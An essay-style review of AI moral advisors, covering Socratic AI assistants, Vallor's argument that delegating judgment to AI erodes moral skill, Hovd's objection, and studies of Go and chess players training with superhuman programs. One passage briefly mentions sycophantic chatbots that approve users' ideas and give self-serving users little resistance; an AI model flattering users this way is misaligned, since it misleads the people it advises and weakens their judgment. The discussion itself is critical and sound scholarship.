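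Lara replies that SocrAI would be neutral about conclusions, though not about how to reason. Whatever someone's values are, she should want to get her facts right and avoid contradicting herself. That seems a good defense of asking who approved the claims, but some of the other criteria are more controversial. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties and no master principle for ranking them, so he would reject the demand for a principle that reconciles happiness with respect. Lara also says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone's interests equal consideration, but the woman is trying to decide whether a friend may count for more. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that Lara and Deckers never specify which patterns of reasoning their assistant should follow, which leaves that choice to whoever builds it.

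Openness may be a better standard than neutrality. Lara's later article with a colleague, *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy* (Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López, 2024), accepts nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that push people in a predictable direction without forcing them, if the user can notice them in time and easily resist them. The assistant may remind a user that she said the opposite last week, but it may not use hidden framing, even if that only pushes her towards doubt. By this standard, the assistant should tell the woman why it is asking about the manager, and perhaps what someone on the other side would ask. Volkman and Gabriels's mentors are open in another way, because a user who knows she is talking to a Stoic can allow for that.

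### Users who are in a hurry or want an excuse

Someone with ten minutes before a meeting may not want to discuss the meaning of loyalty. Even people with time can find such questions unpleasant. Lara acknowledges that in Plato's early dialogues, the people Socrates questions often become tense and hostile. He expects users to be more cooperative if the assistant works like Socrates in the later *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas. But he concedes that the assistant will appeal only to people who already see some value in examining their lives. This is a large concession, because those people may need the help least.

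A related obstacle, according to Landes and colleagues, is that people expect AI assistants to make life easier. According to Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), nobody had yet developed SocrAI commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it. Today the woman can ask any chatbot to question her, without a special product, and tell it to stop as soon as she gets annoyed. Liu, Moore and colleagues warn more generally in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022) that people will probably react to such advisors very differently than designers expect.

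One answer is that an AI should ask questions only when they suit the user's situation. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) argues that a moral assistant should adapt its approach to the situation and to whether the user is anxious, confused or already deliberating. When the woman has ten minutes left, it could give her the one fact she most needs and save the questions for the evening. Defenders of Socratic AI can also say that it is meant for practice beforehand. She can't consult an AI at the charity dinner, but after practicing she might remember to ask herself who else stands to lose.

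A self-serving user is a harder problem, because she may enjoy the questions. If she has already decided to keep quiet, each one gives her a chance to improve her excuse. She can also leave out the driver and the manager, and the assistant won't detect the omission. Sycophantic chatbots provide very little resistance. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that critical judgment needs resistance, of the kind that good friends and teachers provide when they don't approve of all our ideas.

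Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López suggest confronting users with their own earlier statements, since people like to see themselves as consistent. This might work on the woman if she had mentioned the driver before she realized where the conversation was going. They also suggest that the assistant keep users motivated by telling them how their progress compares with other people's, but only when the comparison is favorable. This could make things worse, because it is hard to distinguish from flattery.

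### Consistent but wrong

Suppose after a long conversation the woman adopts the principle that nobody should ever report anyone for taking money from a large company. She applies it even to people she dislikes, and takes back what she said about the driver. She has her facts right, and she accepts that her manager may get the blame. The assistant can find no contradiction in her view, but most people would say its questions have made her judgment worse.

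Volkman and Gabriels trace this objection to Klincewicz (2016). In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, he proposes that AI persuade people who respond to reasons by presenting arguments from theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. The assistant could then argue against her principle, but someone would have to choose the theories. *Limitations of Computational Morality* also objects that he assumes we can easily tell moral from immoral behavior, when people turn to ethics because the answer isn't clear.

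Lara thinks his criteria are stronger than the objection implies. He argues that people would have to give up many widely accepted moral positions if they had to be consistent, precise and well informed. This is plausible for views that rest on factual mistakes, such as false beliefs about what women or members of some race can do. It is less plausible for a consistent egoist, who may have all the facts right and not care about anyone else. Lara and Deckers themselves say that logic can't settle whether to follow egoism to its conclusions. They use this to argue that computers can't make moral judgments, but it also limits what an assistant can achieve by checking a user's logic.

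The warning about common sense gives some protection, since the assistant would tell the woman that few people share her principle. It would have given the same warning to Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Volkman and Gabriels use her case to show that an AI that enforces existing rules could hold back moral progress. Lara and Deckers's assistant would only have asked her to think more carefully, and she would have had good answers.

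Volkman and Gabriels also reply that the objection assumes people have no sound values. A person without any could improve only by obeying the machine, but most people have some decent values that clearer thinking can build on. This seems true of the woman, who cares about her friend and was troubled to learn that her manager might suffer. With several mentors, at least one would probably challenge her new principle directly instead of just checking it for contradictions. She might still keep it, and Lara accepts that incompatible moral views can all pass his tests. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to explain who should supply the right answer, and how the user could recognize it without judging for herself.

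## The case that moral skill is lost when AI does the judging

People who can't judge for themselves can't tell good moral advice from bad. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology can put us in that position by taking away the practice through which we learn to judge. She borrows the idea of deskilling from sociologists, who used it to describe machinists whose craft lost its value when factories bought automated tools.

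### Vallor's argument

Vallor had already applied the idea to soldiers in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). Put as premises and a conclusion, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Practical wisdom depends on moral skills.
2. People develop these skills only through repeated practice with feedback.
3. Some technologies take over the decisions that gave people this practice.
4. So moral skill will decline where people use these technologies, unless they get the practice some other way.

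Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and respond well. In Vallor's example, an honest person wants to tell the truth and also knows whom to tell, when, how and how much. The woman in sales needs this skill when she talks to her friend about the dinners. She could have the skill and still lack the virtue, for example if she loses her nerve or speaks up only to win a promotion. But without the skill, her good intentions may do harm.

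Vallor thinks nobody can get moral skills from ethics textbooks, and she doubts that practice in a simulator feels serious enough to teach them. People need to make real decisions, learn from their mistakes, and be corrected by others who judge better. She says it is an empirical question whether a given technology removes this practice. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them more demanding work.

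The argument is more convincing about acquiring skill than about losing it. A teenager who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may never learn to settle one. It is less obvious that a forty-year-old with decades of practice would forget how. That would happen only if moral skill fades without practice, as a foreign language does.

### Weapons, divided attention and robot carers

Vallor's most detailed example is automated weapons. Suppose a program that defends a government network identifies an attacker and prompts a human supervisor to approve a counterattack. The supervisor would need experience making such decisions to overrule the program sensibly, but the program now makes them all. A supervisor of armed drones may have dozens of drones to watch and a fraction of a second to veto a strike.

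Vallor grants for the sake of argument that machines might one day choose targets more justly than soldiers do. She still thinks we would lose something, because people's ability to make such judgments is good in itself. She compares this ability to craft skills. Even if factories could make every beautiful object we want, it would be sad if nobody could make one by hand.

New media threaten the more ordinary skill of paying attention. People who constantly switch between messages, feeds and videos get less practice at sustained attention, which we need to notice that someone is upset or to hear them out. Robots that look after elderly people could take away practice at caring. Someone who feeds and washes a parent with dementia learns to be patient and to tell what the parent needs, which a family doesn't learn if it leaves all this to a robot.

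None of these cases involves a machine giving moral advice. The woman who asks a chatbot about her friend still has to make the decision and carry it out herself. A chatbot therefore takes away less practice in moral judgment than a weapon that picks its own targets, unless she simply defers to it. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) extends the worry to AI assistants that plan users' days, help resolve their conflicts and advise them on moral questions. Ferdman doesn't object to occasional use, but she argues that an assistant that is always available and always offers more help encourages people to follow plans instead of making them.

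### Moral upskilling, and AI as a mirror

Technology can also increase people's moral skill, which Vallor calls moral upskilling. AI could show soldiers morally important facts about a battlefield that they would otherwise miss, or give them feedback on how well their decisions fit the standards of their profession. Similarly, a chatbot might wait until the woman in sales has decided and then point out that she forgot to consider her manager. This is close to Socratic AI, so Vallor's argument is compatible with some kinds of AI moral advisor.

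She doubts that such uses will spread on their own, because neither markets nor culture currently favor them. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she adds that automation has usually eventually opened new areas for human expertise, but that present technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern.

Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) gives a further reason not to leave moral judgment to AI. She compares systems trained on human data to mirrors, because they have no experience of their own and reflect, with distortions, what people have already said and done. If we let them guide us, we are likely to repeat old mistakes. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Claire Benn make a related point in *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian National University's description of their research project. They write that moral norms change while AI trained on past data reproduces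 past values, so people need enough skill to keep correcting it. Developers train chatbots towards standards they have chosen, so a chatbot's advice isn't just an average of what people have written, but someone with moral skill still has to choose those standards.

### Which skills are at risk

Moral judgment involves several skills, and AI may not affect them all equally. The first is noticing a moral problem, as Brian Patrick Green of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics points out. People usually consult a chatbot only after they have noticed something, so asking it about the expense fraud takes away little practice in noticing. An assistant that reads her email and flags ethical problems would take away much more.

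The ability to tolerate uncertainty seems more likely to be lost. Skeptic's *When AI Thinks for Us* argues that moral reasoning takes shape while people hesitate, and that students lose the habit when AI answers at once. Someone who gets an immediate verdict may never spend an uncomfortable evening wondering what she owes her friend. But hesitation isn't always moral reasoning, since someone who hesitates may just be afraid of talking to her friend.

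Facing the people a decision affects is a skill, and a chatbot can help users avoid practicing it. Ferdman argues that we learn moral attention mainly by meeting others in person, through their voices and the way they look back at us. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) describes the same danger in organizations, where officials come to know the situations they decide about only or mainly through a software tool. If the woman goes to see her friend, she will learn something from her friend's face that she can't learn from the chatbot.

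Finally, people need to take responsibility for their decisions. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that people who run AI systems can avoid guilt and regret by wrongly placing the moral burden on the program. There is some experimental evidence that delegation makes dishonesty easier. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to specify each action. But they were delegating an act rather than asking for advice, and the finding concerns their behavior at the time, so it doesn't show that they had lost any skill.

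### Hovd's objection

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Sigurd Hovd (2023) argues that Vallor looks for deskilling in the wrong place. He says her argument about weapons works only if military virtue is a special kind of virtue that soldiers can learn only in war. He thinks this can't be right, because most soldiers see far too little combat to form any habit from it. And if only combat taught people to judge the conduct of war, elected civilians would be unqualified to oversee an army.

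Hovd illustrates this with one of Vallor's own examples. In March 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops to stop the killing. Vallor cites him to show what morally skilled humans can do in war. Hovd agrees, but points to Thompson's life before the army. Thompson had grown up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been active in the Boy Scouts and his church. Hovd suggests that Thompson brought much of his moral skill to the war with him.

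Hovd argues that deskilling is more likely to come from a change in the institution people act through. He compares this to a change in the rules of a sport. In 1951 and 1964, the National Basketball Association widened the lane in front of the basket, which made its tallest stars less dominant even though their abilities had not changed.

Drones changed the rules of war in a similar way. They are cheap and their pilots are safe, so the United States could carry out many more strikes than before. A pilot who can judge whether one strike is proportionate may have no way to judge how living under armed drones for years affects a population. Hovd concludes that we should worry less about the pilots than about the military leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

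The same thing could happen to the manager who signed the expense claims. If the company gives him software that checks routine claims and has him supervise five times as many employees, he may be as conscientious as ever and still miss the fraud. More practice at moral judgment wouldn't help him much, but a smaller team or a better audit would.

Hovd and Vallor also disagree about what matters. From the institution's point of view, Hovd sees little wrong with moving ethical knowledge out of people's heads and into rules and technology, as long as the institution doesn't lose it. For Vallor, a company that behaved perfectly would still have lost something valuable if none of its employees could tell right from wrong.

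Hovd's objection is convincing about soldiers, but it relies on people learning moral skills elsewhere. An automated weapon takes over one task and doesn't affect what people learn from family, friendship and church. A general-purpose chatbot can give advice in all the places where Thompson learned to judge, so Ferdman's version of the argument fits chatbots better. She agrees with Hovd that we should look beyond the individual, and says it is unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" who resist convenient tools by willpower. But she thinks each person has to build moral skill through practice, and that people learn to value the skill from others who have it. If a woman's friends all ask a chatbot, she may not realize that she lacks a skill worth having.

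### Which skills are worth protecting

Few people mind that they can no longer weave baskets. Kwame Anthony Appiah, the columnist whose advice raters compared with GPT-4's, discusses such losses in an essay for The Atlantic (excerpted in Bownds, 2025). He argues that human capability lies in networks of people as well as in individuals. For example, nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch. So perhaps we could also rely on others, or on an AI, for moral judgment.

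*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that we should protect the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy and can let others go. On this view, using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator is fine, but there is something wrong with letting a language model choose whom you date. The protected skills include the general capacities people need to make informed decisions over a lifetime and those that communities need for democratic decision-making. They also include capacities that AI supposedly can't simulate, such as moral cognition.

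The abstract lists four arguments for this view. One is that dependence on AI is unhealthy, and another is that an electromagnetic pulse could leave people without their machines. The other two are based on the value of autonomy and the right to an open future. Philosophers mostly apply the idea of an open future to children, whose upbringing should not close off choices they may later want to make.

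The claim about what AI can't simulate is the weakest part of the argument, because people already rely on chatbots for moral advice, whether or not real moral cognition is involved. The appeal to autonomy doesn't need that claim, and it also explains why moral judgment differs from making pencils. Anyone can check whether a pencil writes, but a person who can't judge moral questions has no similar way to test the advice she gets.

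Even so, the approach doesn't specify how much practice a protected skill needs. Someone can ask a chatbot about one hard decision a year and remain a competent judge. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the subtler risk that people may always delegate the same narrow task first. Someone might keep making her own decisions but have a chatbot write every apology, and gradually become bad at apologizing.

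### Whether people practice enough for AI to matter

The woman may discover fraud by a close friend once in her life. If moral skill depended on cases like that, hardly anyone would have it, with or without AI. She more plausibly maintains it through small decisions, such as whether to tell a colleague that his presentation was dull, or who should get the credit for a sale. She makes several of these a day and asks nobody about most of them. Ethics was rarely the main topic in the conversations Anthropic sampled, so chatbots probably take little of this practice away from a typical user. The argument applies much better to people who repeatedly ask a chatbot whether what they are doing is okay.

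It is also unclear how much people learn from this daily practice. Vallor's argument depends on people getting feedback, and moral feedback is poor. A colleague may thank someone for her honesty and still resent her for years. With feedback like that, people can practice for decades and mostly become more confident in their biases. Lazar and Benn consider the more radical objection that people can learn moral judgment purely by thinking about it. They expect to reject this objection because judging well requires sensitivity to what matters in a situation, which people are unlikely to have without much experience.

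How quickly moral skill would fade depends partly on what kind of ability it is. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think the worry that reliance on AI erodes learned skills is well grounded, but they suspect that basic cognitive abilities are more resilient, since even deliberate training barely changes them. People who train on a cognitive task mostly get better at that task alone. Moral judgment may involve both kinds of ability. After years of relying on AI, a person might still recognize when someone is frightened but have lost the skill of weighing a friend's interests against a stranger's.

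### Whether time saved on easy cases would go to hard ones

An optimist could say that AI should handle the easy cases so that people can focus on the hard ones. Green compares this to how airlines use autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight and leave takeoff and landing, which require the most skill, to the pilots. He asks whether we could turn to the biggest ethical problems, such as hunger and world peace, if AI solved the easier ones. Lazar and Benn hope, more modestly, that parents with robots to cook dinner would spend the time saved on their children.

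But Lazar and Benn also think we learn to judge hard cases by dealing with simple ones. If AI takes all the simple cases, people will be out of practice when it fails and leaves them with a hard one. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in industry. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems sometimes assign tasks to people to keep them in practice, even if this is slightly inefficient. Lazar and Benn similarly suggest that an AI ask for human judgment on a random sample of decisions. However, if moral practice is like cognitive training and mainly improves the tasks practiced, making many easy decisions may do little to prepare anyone for a hard one.

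Employers can arrange such a division of labor, but nobody arranges it for a person with a chatbot. She also has no reason to ask about easy cases, because she already knows what to do, so she asks about hard ones like the fraud. This reverses the pilots' arrangement, because she handles the routine decisions herself and hands over the difficult ones. Her small daily decisions would maintain her basic skills, but she would lose practice at the kind of decision she faces at the charity dinner. There is also no guarantee that she will spend the time she saves on other people.

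There is little direct evidence on whether people lose moral skill when AI judges for them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews, although researchers have measured lost skill in medicine and other work. Lazar and Benn propose an experiment in which people make moral decisions by themselves, with partial automation or with full automation, and then get a chance to cheat on a task. More cheating after full automation would suggest that delegation temporarily weakens people's sense of responsibility. It would not show whether they had become worse at judging, a decline that might take years and would appear only in cases they had to decide alone.

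## Whether professional Go players improved after superhuman programs

Professional Go players have trained for almost ten years with programs that judge positions better than they do, but they must play tournaments without the programs' help. If relying on a better judge made people worse at judging, we should see it in their games by now.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A professional game lasts a little over 200 moves. Black moves first, so White is compensated with extra points, usually 6.5 or 7.5. Players tend to start in the corners, where they know many standard sequences, called joseki, by heart.

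Before 2016, Go programs played like amateurs. Lee Sedol and other experts expected him to win all five games against AlphaGo, but he won only one. Players could study AlphaGo's games, but Google DeepMind did not release the program. Players first got access to superhuman programs in 2017, when Leela reached that level with a February update. The open-source Leela Zero came out on October 25 that year, and KataGo, now a favorite for training, came later.

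### Scoring 70 years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers subtracted the winning chance that each move lost, compared with KataGo's own choice, from 100:

Decision Quality Index = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

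A move that lowers Black's chance from 52 percent to 49.5 scores 97.5, and one as good as KataGo's own choice scores 100.

They also measured how early each game left every sequence on record, using a method long familiar in chess:

Novelty Index = 60 − the number of the first move that makes the game differ from all earlier ones

A game scores 50 if its first nine moves have been played before, in the same order, but its tenth has never followed them. A game that first departs from the record at move 25 scores 35. The index starts from 60 because the researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had suggested players learned most from AI.

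Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers adjusted for who was playing, so the arrival of stronger young players can't explain the rise by itself. Novelty also rose then, after declining for decades because every game adds to the record and makes it harder for the next one to be new. But greater novelty doesn't mean greater variety, since players can all leave the old openings for the same new ones.

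### Whether novel moves became better

The paper's title suggests that AI improved players' decisions by making them more novel. To test this, Shin and colleagues estimated how a move's quality depended on whether it came after superhuman AI and whether it was the novel move of its game:

Quality = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × After × Novel + adjustments for the player and the move number

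"After" is 1 for moves made after superhuman AI arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for the first move that takes a game off the record and 0 for every other move. The last term is there because the cost of novelty may have changed. Adding up the coefficients gives the average quality of each kind of move, compared with ordinary moves before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
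| Ordinary moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.51 | 1.11 |

Novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than ordinary ones before AI, but only 0.09 points worse afterwards. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that after AI, novel moves contributed more to decision quality than familiar ones, but the coefficients show only that novel moves improved more than familiar ones did.

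Novel moves also can't have contributed much to the overall improvement. Each game has at most one by this definition, so roughly one move in 60 is novel. Even with a gain almost twice as large, these moves account for only about 3 percent of the total improvement.

That doesn't refute the idea that novelty helped, because "ordinary" moves include every move after the novel one, even though nobody has faced those positions before. More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, so most "ordinary" moves are played after the game has diverged from every recorded game. Players may have improved because they left the old openings early and reached better positions. But we can't tell from this regression, and Shin and colleagues leave it to future research whether AI increased novelty and novelty then improved decisions.

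### Who improved, and in which part of the game

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied the years around the change more closely. They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, 749,190 moves in all. Before February 2017, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 percent. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so this adds up to about 11 points per game, although the opponent usually improved by about as much.

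Players made fewer serious errors too. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's winning chance fell by ten percentage points or more from one of their moves to the next. Errors in the opening fell by 33.7 percent, from about one per player every six games to one every nine. The largest drop in a player's winning chance during the opening shrank by 21.9 percent, from about 6.5 percentage points to 5.

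Players of every level improved, and those under 27 gained between 0.20 and 0.27 points more per move than older players. The weakest fifth reduced their losses by up to 49 percent and the strongest tenth by up to 45 percent, so the gap between them narrowed slightly.

Younger players' win rate against older ones also rose, from 53.1 percent in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5 percent in the following three years. After adjusting for who was playing and their rankings, Choi and colleagues estimated the rise in young players' chances of winning at 2.4 percentage points. Game results are useful evidence because they don't depend on a program's evaluation of anyone's moves. But better opening moves explained only about a fifth of the rise. The rest may come from better play later in the game, or from young players maturing for reasons unrelated to AI.

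The improvement was largest at the start of the game. Younger players gained 0.203 points more per move than older ones over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. An advantage confined to the first 30 moves would have averaged 0.034 over 180, so younger players also gained more later in the game. By a rough calculation, about a third of their total advantage came after move 30, where the advantage per move was about a tenth as large as in the opening.

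Choi and colleagues think AI helps most in the opening because players are most uncertain there. With few stones on the board, nobody can work out the consequences of every option, so players used to rely on convention. Another explanation may be that openings are easier to memorize.

### Looking inside the program's choices

Professionals seem to have learned very little from AlphaGo's victory alone. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. In the 19 months after Lee Sedol's defeat, players could replay and discuss AlphaGo's games, but their moves barely improved. Their moves clearly improved only after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017.

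The researchers' explanation is that AlphaGo's games showed players only its moves, while Leela Zero also let them see the alternatives it had evaluated. Players can load their own games into Leela Zero and see where their chance of winning dropped. For that position, the program displays several candidate moves, each with its win rate and the moves predicted to follow. It doesn't explain the moves in words, so players have to work out the reasons themselves.

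A strong amateur described how this works in a reply to an essay by Henrik Karlsson. Suppose the program recommends a move that looks bad because the opponent has an obvious answer, but the opponent doesn't play that answer in the program's continuation. The player can play that answer himself, ask the program to analyze the new position, and discover that the answer fails because of a particular stone nearby. He then knows what to look for next time. He could only have guessed the reason from AlphaGo's game records.

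Karlsson had suggested a different explanation, that an open-source program may have helped because people could see a great many examples of good play and absorb the patterns without thinking about the reasons behind them. His impression from online forums was that players mostly use these programs to find their biggest mistakes and pay little attention to the reasoning. The amateur replied that casual players on forums are a poor guide to how professionals study. He added that the two explanations are compatible, since someone who keeps testing alternatives also sees many examples.

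The timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because Leela Zero gave players something to inspect, a sparring partner at any hour and an endless supply of games all at once. The change was also more gradual than the dates suggest. Choi and colleagues date it to Leela's update in February 2017, eight months before Leela Zero's release, but by their estimate the gain was only 0.22 points per move in the first quarter after the update and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. If professionals simply needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, their progress might have looked much the same.

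Even so, the top professionals say that examining a program's analysis is central to how they study. Shin Jin-seo, the world's highest-ranked player, said in 2019 that he looks at a program's suggestions, reviews other positions, and learns from the winning probability of each move. He later said that the old custom of replaying a game with colleagues to find the mistakes had become "almost meaningless." The program replaced some of his discussion with other players, but he still thinks it helped him enormously.

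This resembles what Landes and colleagues call learning by inspiration, because Shin can check whether a move fails by playing it out on the board instead of having to trust the program.

### Understanding or memorization

In a 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tested whether players scored better simply because they had memorized the programs' moves. About 40 percent of all the human moves matched KataGo's, and when the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Karlsson's essay attributes 40 percent of the improvement to moves that players could have memorized, but the figure is a share of all moves.

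Moves 21 to 50 improved as well. Players can't have memorized the exact positions, because by move 21, 99 percent of games have left every sequence on record. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorized line should have run out.

The researchers also tested whether players had copied their novelties from programs. Novel moves came earlier in the game even among those that KataGo would not have chosen. The researchers then generated 600,000 moves by having a program play itself, and added them to the record as if they predated AI's arrival. If players had been copying sequences like these, many of their novelties would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

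The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale, who trains with AI, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Go players don't memorize in the way these tests assume. Chess players can memorize whole-board positions because almost every piece may affect the next move, whereas Go players memorize joseki, which are sequences for a single corner. The corners barely interact early in the game, so a player who knew only 30 sequences could combine them across four corners in up to 810,000 ways. The whole-board position may therefore be new even if every move was memorized.

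The blogger describes a practice game that, from move 7, no longer matched any game in a database of 80,000. Yet every move through move 36 was one the player had memorized for that part of the board. The study's measure would count 30 of those memorized moves as novel.

The blogger adds that an opening position often has more than ten moves that are about equally good, and that strong players know most of them. Someone who plays KataGo's third choice may have memorized it as thoroughly as the first, and an opponent who departs from the first choice often switches to another line that both players know.

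The blogger interprets the data as showing that players improved only up to about move 60, which matters little because the opening rarely decides a game. In a typical tournament game, the blogger makes no more than five or ten real decisions before then. The harder decisions come later, when the corners begin to affect one another and memory no longer helps. If players had understood the patterns they took from AI, they should have improved at these decisions too. The blogger concludes that most experts have learned to copy AI in the opening and have gained little else.

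The blogger's final objection is that win rates exaggerate early mistakes. On the blogger's home computer, White's chance of winning on an empty board is 60 percent with 7.5 points of compensation and 44 percent with 6.5. So when the game is close, a one-point mistake can lower a player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Late in the game, one player is usually well ahead, and even a large blunder may barely change the win rate. A player with a 10 percent chance of winning, for example, can't lose another 15 percentage points. An index that measures lost win rate therefore makes openings look more important than they are.

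The blogger is right about most of the memorization tests. A player who had memorized many corner sequences would pass the tests that remove exact matches, look at moves 21 to 50, and examine replies to unexpected moves. The two novelty tests are better evidence, because they make it unlikely that players copied whole openings from programs. But they can't rule out that players combined memorized corners in new ways, which would also produce plenty of early novelty. Professionals do seem to train partly by copying. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that they practice daily by reproducing the moves that programs suggest.

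The critique does not refute the improvement itself. Win-rate losses are misleading for comparing move 20 with move 120, but the blogger accepts that they work for comparing moves at the same stage of the game. They can therefore be used to compare openings from 2010 with openings from 2020.

The claim that players stopped improving around move 60 is weaker. It relies on the 2021 study by Shin, Kim and Kim, who found gains up to move 50 and none after that. But they counted each player's moves separately, so a player's 50th move is about the 100th move of the game. This also explains why professionals in that study did worst between moves 30 and 60, which puzzled the blogger because the difficult part of the game comes later. By the usual count, these are moves 60 to 120, which is the difficult part. However, the 2023 study used the usual count and reported gains only up to move 50, so the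 gains may end anywhere between moves 50 and 100 of the game. None of the studies found a clear improvement in the second half of the game.

Players could have improved somewhat in the later stages even with a flat score there. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, the game is closer to even when they reach the middle, and the same error lowers a player's win rate more than it did when one side was already ahead. Researchers could check this by scoring moves in points of territory, which KataGo also estimates.

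There are also signs that players have learned more than sequences. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse after a match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo in July 2026. Morse says people expected players to copy AI's new patterns, but he thinks the deeper lesson was that any pattern can be worth breaking off early, depending on the rest of the board. Applying this lesson requires judging the whole board each time, which is the skill the blogger thinks players have failed to acquire.

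The match shows how memory and judgment can work together. Shin had two extra stones, worth about 18 points, but lost the first game after starting a fight he couldn't win. In the second, he chose a joseki that fills much of one corner. According to Morse, KataGo treated this as a complicated fight in which a human was likely to go wrong, but Shin had already memorized the answers from KataGo. He chose the sequence because it left less room to lose his lead. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

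The conditions favored Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Still, his two-stone handicap alone doesn't make a win likely. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, beats professionals about 90 percent of the time with the same handicap, although the humans in those games have only a minute per move. Shin had copied the joseki from a program, but he judged for himself when it would be useful. It is unclear whether the average professional can do the same.

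### A change that reached everyone at once

The studies lack a proper control group because the free programs of 2017 reached all professionals at about the same time. In Shin and colleagues' long record, the quality of play had stayed nearly flat through six decades of other changes, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The closest thing to a comparison group is South Korean professionals doing military service. Nearly all Korean men serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in the army could enter at most one tournament a month, and they lacked the time and the powerful computers to study with AI. Shin, Kim and Kim found that players outside the army improved after Leela Zero's release, while those in the army showed no reliable improvement except in one month.

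Soldiers practiced less than other players, but this was also true before 2017, so it can't by itself explain why the two groups diverged when they did. However, soldiers would have missed any new training method, whether or not it used AI. The group must also have been small, because the whole study covered only 357 players, so a real but modest improvement among soldiers could easily go undetected.

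Choi and colleagues compared groups with more and less exposure to AI. Besides the difference between young and old players, they found that professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo never played a match and people took less interest in it. They also looked at Crazy Stone, a 2015 program far weaker than the professionals. Professionals did not improve after its release, so having a computer to play against wasn't enough.

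Each of these comparisons has a weakness. For example, young players may learn faster from any source, and Japan differs from its neighbors in more than its exposure to AI. But AI is a much simpler explanation than some other factor that appeared around 2017 and favored the young over the old, China and Korea over Japan, and civilians over soldiers.

A remaining worry is that the same programs train players and score their moves. Players who study with Leela Zero will naturally choose moves that it rates highly, so they might score better without playing better. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) gives some reassurance. In games between humans, winners' moves in the early and middle game fell short of the program's choice by 3.43 points on average, and losers' moves by 3.88. The program's score is therefore related to who wins, though only loosely. Younger players'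 better results against older ones also suggest that higher scores reflect better play.

The size of AI's effect is harder to estimate than its direction. Older players and Japanese players used the same free programs, so comparing them with heavier users probably understates the effect.

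## Whether chess players improved after strong computers

For twelve years, chess had a large group of players with almost no access to chess computers, a comparison group that the Go studies lack. The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players could hardly get such a machine before 1989, because Soviet industry made no competitive model and a Western embargo kept out devices with microchips.

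### Players with and without a chess computer

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay in *Training with AI* to estimate how much the machines helped. They followed about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union through more than 500,000 games between 1970 and 2000. Their main measure was the Elo rating, which rises with each win and falls with each loss by an amount that depends on the opponent's strength. Ratings range from about 800 points for a novice to almost 2,900 for the world's best player.

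Western players might have improved after 1977 for many reasons, such as better opening theory. So the researchers compared how much each group changed:

Effect of access = change among Western players − change among Soviet players

Anything that helped players everywhere cancels out because it adds to both groups' changes. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have developed in parallel without chess computers. They did develop in parallel before 1977, then Western players pulled ahead, and the gap closed again after 1989.

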